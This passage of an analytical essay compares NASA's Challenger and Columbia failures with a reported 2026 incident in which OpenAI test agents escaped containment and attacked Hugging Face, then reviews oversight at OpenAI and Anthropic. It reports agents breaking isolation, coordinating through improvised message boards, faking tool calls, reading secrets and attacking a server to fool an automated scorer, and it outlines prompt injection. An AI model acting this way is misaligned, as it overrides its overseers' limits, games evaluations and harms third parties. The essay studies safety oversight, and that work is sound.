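| Escalation | The launch constraint and the engineers' objections stopped at Marshall. |
| Authority | Headquarters could stop a launch, and Hardy said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. |
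| Independence | NASA and its contractor mostly reviewed their own work. |

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The Commission was harsher on the managers than Vaughan was. It found that they had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's verdict was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

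Vaughan started with much the same view but abandoned it. "Acceptable risk", the phrase that had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle because NASA required engineers to judge whatever risks remained after they had done all they could. A waiver was a document signed after an extra review. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written earlier analyses that found the rings acceptable. She concluded that the accident was a mistake by people who were following the rules.

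Vaughan is persuasive about what the managers intended, but less so about whether they followed the rules. Under Marshall's written definition, a launch constraint stayed in force until someone had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Heat reached the O-rings again on five of the six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint. NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level, but Marshall failed to do so. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, yet the head of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

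Boisjoly disliked her account for a different reason. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since Reinartz could have made a phone call that evening.

Once a shuttle has exploded, every earlier sign of trouble looks like a clear warning. Vaughan criticizes the Commission for this hindsight bias. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. To avoid the same bias, she reconstructed the decisions in the order people had made them. At the time, undamaged flights followed damaged ones, some causes of damage looked unlikely to recur, and damage eventually became so common that it seemed routine.

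The criticism also applies to her own concept. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same danger rating as the boosters, and NASA regularly flew with known flaws that did no harm. Accidents, like other published failures, are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often a tolerated flaw ends in disaster. But the change in the standard was visible before the accident. By July 1985 anyone at Marshall could have compared 171 thousandths of an inch with the predicted maximum of 90 and the original standard of zero.

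### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory.

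After Challenger, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at each centre still reported to the centre's director, and their money came from the activities they were supposed to check.

The Columbia board recommended a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to rule on departures from the requirements. It later ran the authority through the engineering departments of its centres. This kept the authority independent of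 programme managers, but less independent of the centres than the board had wanted.

### Rehberger's warning about AI products

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Rehberger argues that companies treat language models' output as reliable even though the models do not follow instructions consistently. The companies let the models take actions with real consequences and, because most of these actions go well, relax or drop human oversight.

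He is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. He thinks companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will care before such an attack causes serious economic harm.

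The Challenger analogy fits the central mistake, which is to treat a run of good outcomes as proof of safety. The mistake may be even worse with AI products. Millions of uneventful uses are good evidence of how often a model makes ordinary errors, but they reveal little about attackers, who can wait until the product has access to something worth stealing. NASA also inspected its boosters after nearly every flight and measured the damage, while a company may never find out that an attack almost succeeded.

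The analogy is weaker when it comes to deviance from a standard. NASA originally had a clear one, that no hot gas should touch the rings, and departed from it in steps that can be dated. Many AI companies may never have had a rule against acting on a model's unchecked output. Without such a rule, a company may be reckless, but it has not normalized a departure from its own standard. To show that a company has done so, an investigator would need its written standard and records of its decisions to accept exceptions. Few AI companies have published such records, though some have emerged about the warnings at OpenAI in 2026.

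## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own and can use software tools. About six weeks before the break-in, some OpenAI staff had noticed agents breaking the limits of their tasks, and others noticed it two weeks before the break-in.

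OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), sent on 29 July, that the incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made". Both descriptions can be true. Almost everything outsiders know about those decisions comes from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August. OpenAI has reasons to be selective about its own failures, although the report includes some embarrassing admissions.

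At the time of the break-in, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security holes in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities and relied on isolation to contain the agents, but they got past it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that could not solve a task tended to look for ways to cheat.

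### What staff knew between May and July

On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a software repository that many agents shared. Other agents added notes, and the repository became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not say which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, whom the team told, or whether it could have stopped the training. The team may have raised a concern that somebody else dismissed, or it may have thought the behaviour too minor to report. Either way, agents were still using the repository to communicate a month later.

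On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gave no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought that agents in a hacking test were roughly supposed to behave like hackers. The staff apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator access to the repository the day before. The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI did not name that person or state whether the advice reached anyone more senior.

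The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of the repository knocked it offline late on 4 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the repository offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement with the known holes closed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day.

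People at OpenAI had the power to interrupt the work and used it, but they treated the episode as a software fault. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point that the message board existed, or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days before the repair began. If the leaders had known, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would look for another hole.

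Within a day of the restart, on 8 July, the agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Three outside researchers whom OpenAI had allowed to examine its records counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

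When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, nobody at OpenAI knew that the company's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. Another alert came on 19 July, after agents had started attacking OpenAI's systems again. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

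On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the research model and closely related models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more copy in use. Without a complete list of where a model is running, people with the authority to halt it may not be able to stop every copy.

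OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who investigated it let the run continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is a fair description of the later period from 8 to 19 July.

### Was it normalization of deviance?

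The decision of 27 June resembles one round of the sequence Vaughan found at NASA, in which engineers investigated a sign of danger, officials accepted the risk and work continued. OpenAI also had a standard it could depart from, because it intended the agents in these evaluations to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

But normalization takes a series of such decisions. NASA made them over several years, while the record at OpenAI covers about six weeks. There is also no evidence that the staff on call in June knew about the observations in May. When responders found the more serious break-in on 5 July, they shut the repository down and repaired it instead of classifying the break-in as acceptable.

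Familiarity with cheating by models may also have influenced how staff interpreted the warnings. OpenAI describes such cheating as a common problem in training and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. People who see it regularly could easily take an improvised message board for another example. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May. But the interviews took place after the break-in, and the researchers may have learned this from the investigation.

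The restart on 7 July looks much more like a failure of escalation. Two groups of employees had seen the agents communicating, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about it. Similarly, at NASA, engineers' doubts about cold weather did not reach the officials who could have stopped the launch. The information could have been lost at OpenAI without anyone hiding it. A responder who reports an incident as a software flaw that has been fixed could leave out the message board because it seems incidental.

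The staff who gave the advice of 27 June had most of the important facts, so poor escalation does not explain it. They either misjudged those facts or had no rule that made unauthorised communication between agents a reason to stop. The second explanation seems likely, because OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and it began to define which model behaviours require escalation only after the break-in. A security specialist would naturally ask what the agents had damaged, while a researcher who studies whether models follow their developers' intentions might have been more worried that the agents were cooperating at all.

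### How much is hindsight?

OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, because an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

The warnings look clearer now because OpenAI's investigators picked them out after learning of the break-in. OpenAI did not publish how many other alerts its responders handled in May and June, or how many of those were harmless. If there were hundreds, the 27 June alert may not have stood out. Agents that attack software for a test will probably set off security tools fairly often, and a team that halted every run after an alert might never finish an evaluation.

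The danger was already known. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years and that others often dismissed them as alarmist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had also run a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as participants. The study, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping from test environments. The OpenAI employees on call in June may never have read it, but the company had good reason to have prepared them for such a case.

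A responder also did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to justify a pause. If stopping a run costs c, a serious incident would cost H, and p is the probability that stopping would prevent the incident, then a pause is worthwhile when:

p × H > c

Suppose an incident would be 500 times as bad as the pause. Stopping would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.2% chance of preventing one. The staff on call had confirmed that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had authorised, so it is hard to believe that the chance of serious trouble looked smaller than 0.2%, even without hindsight. This assumes that H includes damage to outsiders, which a team under pressure to finish an evaluation may not count.

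It is less certain that stopping this run would have protected Hugging Face. The attack came from new runs that OpenAI started after the repair, and the agents got out through a different flaw. A pause on 27 June would have helped if it had led to a wider review of how OpenAI contained its agents. If staff had just closed the known hole and restarted the run, the attack might still have happened.

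Acting in May could have achieved more. The research model was still in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply during the training run it examined. Removing the board in May might therefore have changed how the model behaved in July. But the team that saw the board that month had less alarming evidence than the responders in June, so stopping the work would have been harder to justify.

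The same six questions give these answers for the period before the break-in:

| Question | OpenAI before the break-in |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI described technical controls on its evaluations, but no board that had to approve each one. |
| Information | Responders had security alerts. Monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on coding by employees, not on research runs. |
| Judgement | Staff found the message board on 27 June but advised that the run could continue. |
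| Escalation | Leaders did not know about the board in early July, although two groups of employees had seen it. |
| Authority | Responders could shut systems down, as they did on 5 July. OpenAI did not say who made the final decision on 27 June. |
| Independence | OpenAI's own staff ran the evaluations and handled the alerts. |

### The changes to incident response

OpenAI's plan of action covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will define levels of severity and the response each requires. Signs that call for escalation will include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The procedure will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Clear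 rules on who held those powers might have changed what happened on 7 July.

OpenAI has also extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to research runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

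The second 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The opposite rule applied the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was not ready. On 19 July OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs.

Even so, the rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders that day attributed the alert to a hacking test. They would not have had to pause if OpenAI counts an alert as false when the activity is real but appears to belong to an evaluation. The new severity levels should settle whether it does, but when OpenAI published its report, it was still developing them and reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals.

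OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It tested this after learning what the agents had done and did not publish a false alarm rate. If the system pages people too often, they will have the same reason to discount alerts as the reviewers in the earlier example with 58 flags. The 27 June alert had also given OpenAI two weeks' warning, far more than the new system would have.

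In October METR published a test of this kind of oversight. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing the test, since weaknesses are easier to fix when friendly testers find them.

Anthropic had allowed a similar test earlier. METR published the results in March, and its tester again found several weaknesses. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. It is therefore hard to tell how much the earlier test protected Anthropic. The disclosures suggest that the problem was not limited to OpenAI's staff.

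### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned for only two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. For the first two visits they had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search before the third visit brought the total to about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

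OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. None of the questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had known or decided. The period included the alert of 27 June, but almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

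As a result, the investigation cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the on-call decision. OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but did not specify which ones. Outsiders have had to revise their understanding of events before. After OpenAI researchers described the message boards at a security conference on 5 August, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* said the agents had been communicating "unnoticed by humans". Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed the communication in May. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew this at the time of the conference.

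The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. The records were too long for three people to read, so they analysed most of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that the model's analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent they described, and one did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They checked samples by hand but expected that other errors remained.

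OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. For example, it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained the research model. It also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. They stated at the top of their report that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where noted. These terms look a little better than those of an earlier review, in which METR examined OpenAI's safety tests for a model that OpenAI was about to release. METR disclosed in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) that a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the published text.

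Critics thought the investigation was much too limited. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the small team, the short period and the lack of access to the main model. Another wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the investigators back. This commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Two policy experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

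Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about this pressure. They said that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they still stood by their conclusions. METR did not take payment from OpenAI and had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it was probably more worried about losing access than money.

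There is some evidence that OpenAI did not dictate the findings. OpenAI's own report explained the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. They also reported a finding unfavourable to OpenAI, that about 7% of the records they examined contained tool calls that agents had successfully faked. Their account of the agents is probably reliable in outline. The objection about scope is harder to answer, because even a fully independent team could not have explained the decision of 27 June by answering those seven questions.

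METR had asked for more access than OpenAI gave it. The day before the two reached their agreement, METR published a proposal for independent inquiries into the root causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain models without parts of that data to find the cause. METR acknowledged that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI granted interviews and most of the records, but no access to the research model, and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

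Even METR's fuller proposal, as The Decoder describes it, concentrates on why a model misbehaved and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could explain the agents' conduct in detail without establishing why the run continued on 27 June. The Rogers Commission partly relied on questioning the engineers and managers who had been on the call the night before the Challenger launch to learn why it went ahead. The equivalent for OpenAI would be to interview the internal team from May, the staff on call in June and the leaders who handled the repair in July, and to compare their answers with their messages from the time.

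Public officials may still obtain those messages. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the week it published its report. OpenAI later faced a Senate inquiry, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

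## Who can stop a model at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether the company's models are safe enough to release. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tracks these because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

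OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, could make existing dangers much worse, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

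### From the advisory group to the chief executive

Before a release, OpenAI sends the test results to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend the release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. Under the framework, the group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

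Altman or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can make a decision without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group is therefore an advisory board, like Axon's, but its members work for the person they advise. They should be much better informed than Axon's outside advisers, because they review the reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

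Employees who suspect a breach of the framework can report it. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, oversees management's decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the framework lets the board reverse them.

### The committee's power to halt a release

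OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety, and Altman was one of its first members (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and would otherwise have been reviewing his own decisions.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, and OpenAI made commitments to both so that they would not object.

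The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the risk thresholds. On safety and security, the committee and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum.

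The memorandum is less clear about work before a release. It gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, and the measures the committee can require might include stopping a training run, but it explicitly lets the committee halt only releases. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them.

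A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to define the committee's right of approval. OpenAI has not published the contract's wording, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring and is run by staff of two advocacy groups.

### Who sits on the committee

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. In November 2025, its other three members, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, also sat on the company's board (Fortune, 2025). Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

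OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to check the company, but nearly the same people ran both. In early September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who was not also on the company's board. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the nonprofit a year to find a second such director.

Later that month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He can observe the company's board but has no vote on it, so his appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition. Christiano led research at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend, left in 2021, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is keeping his government post but in that role will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

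If nobody has left, the committee now has five members, two of whom are not on the company's board. Christiano's expertise may matter as much as his independence, because he and Kolter can read a technical report on a model critically, while other directors may have to rely on management's explanation of it.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, because the company needed its employees and investors, even though they had no vote on the decision.

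An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if directors stopped a model they considered dangerous. Staff might well support them, particularly if the directors could explain the danger.

Delaying a model is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and the committee has done so. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

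This is the best evidence that the committee can use its power. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Management apparently agreed to each request, so it is also unknown what would happen if Altman refused.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, is also a public benefit corporation. An outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them control the election of the other three directors.

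The trust can therefore choose a majority of the board, but it does not directly decide whether to release a model. To stop a release that management wanted, the trustees might have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The model could easily be released before this process was finished.

It is also unclear whether the directors would have to approve a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such questions.

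The founders' votes protect Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want it to release models faster, but also protect the founders from shareholders who want it to slow down. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

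A designated officer within Anthropic's management oversees the company's safety framework. The framework used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a February 2026 revision.

A written pledge helps employees who want to stop, because they can point to it instead of having to win the argument again. The main argument against it is that pausing does little good if a less careful competitor carries on. OpenAI's framework addresses this by letting the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce this publicly, conclude that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

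### OpenAI's August pause

As soon as it discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August, when it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

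The fullest explanation came on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as its reasons.

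By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In a separate test based on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

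Four days earlier, on 28 August, OpenAI had restarted the large training run. It said that new safety and security requirements were in place, including stronger isolation. OpenAI estimated that its extended monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI also tested Astra on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation involved in the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the comparison itself, and Astra may behave differently outside a simulation.

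In both posts, OpenAI wrote only that "we" ordered the pause and approved the restart, without naming a person or body. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would normally make such decisions, so management probably made these. It is still possible that the committee asked for the pause or had to approve the restart. OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in.

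### Writing the safeguards during the pause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical. It had worked out the safeguards in the weeks before the designation, while some training of Astra continued under stricter controls. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising measures it should have settled in advance.

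OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and in early August OpenAI merely suspected that Astra was Critical. The company could also learn from the break-in, which a standard written in 2025 might not have anticipated, and in August it promised to update the framework.

The weakness is that OpenAI set the standard and then judged whether it had met it, all while a valuable model was waiting. A standard written a year earlier would have been harder to tailor to Astra. There is no evidence that OpenAI tailored the standard this way, but outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with.

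### The second pause and the shelved release

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, about three weeks after the August restart. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

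This casts some doubt on the decision to restart. OpenAI had said in August that its new network controls should keep a single compromised job or service from giving a model access to the internet. But the company contained the September incident, and pausing so soon after a restart must have been unwelcome.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take more effort.

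OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders could not question the evidence before training resumed. Neither newspaper reported who had approved the restart.

While training was paused in September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope, since a model that keeps trying may ignore a boundary.

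OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, because of how it behaved in tests. This is stronger evidence of a working safety process than the August pause, which followed a serious break-in. Public concern about OpenAI's agents may have made the decision easier, since a release that went wrong in October would have been especially damaging. CBS News did not report whether Jain, Altman or the committee made the decision.

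Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. A company free to withhold a dangerous model is also free to release it, and the next decision may come when money is tighter or a competitor is ahead. His objection would apply even if the committee had made the decision, because the committee is part of OpenAI.

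### Anthropic's suspended work

Anthropic's models had also hacked real systems during testing. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks and systems in which a model trains) for several weeks. It did so six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company may still stop some work without a binding promise. But this pause was narrower than the old pledge, covering part of the company's training rather than its development as a whole.

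Nothing in Frazier's reading of the prospectus suggests that management had to ask the board or the trust before suspending or resuming this work. The trust's power to replace directors is better suited to a lasting disagreement about the company's direction than to a testing problem that needs an answer the same day.

The six questions give these answers for the two companies:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
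|---|---|---|
| Scope | The committee oversees development and release, but its power to halt training is not explicit. | The trust chooses directors. It is unclear whether a release must go to the board. |
| Information | The committee's chair receives what the company's directors see. | Trustees are outsiders, so they probably depend on what the company tells them. |
| Judgement | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests, but needed a second pause soon after the August restart. | Much depends on the character of the trustees and the directors they choose. |
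| Escalation | From the advisory group to the chief executive, with review by the committee. | From management to the directors, a majority of whom the trust can replace. |
| Authority | The committee can halt a release. | The trust can change the board's majority, but this is an indirect way to stop a model. |
| Independence | Most committee members appear to sit on the company's board as well. | Trustees should have no financial interest, but the founders helped select the first ones. |

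### Overlapping boards and missing information

Critics doubt that OpenAI's directors can put the nonprofit's mission first when they also run the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

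The critics also think the committee lacks the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view. But five part-time directors without staff would struggle to check the company's account of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

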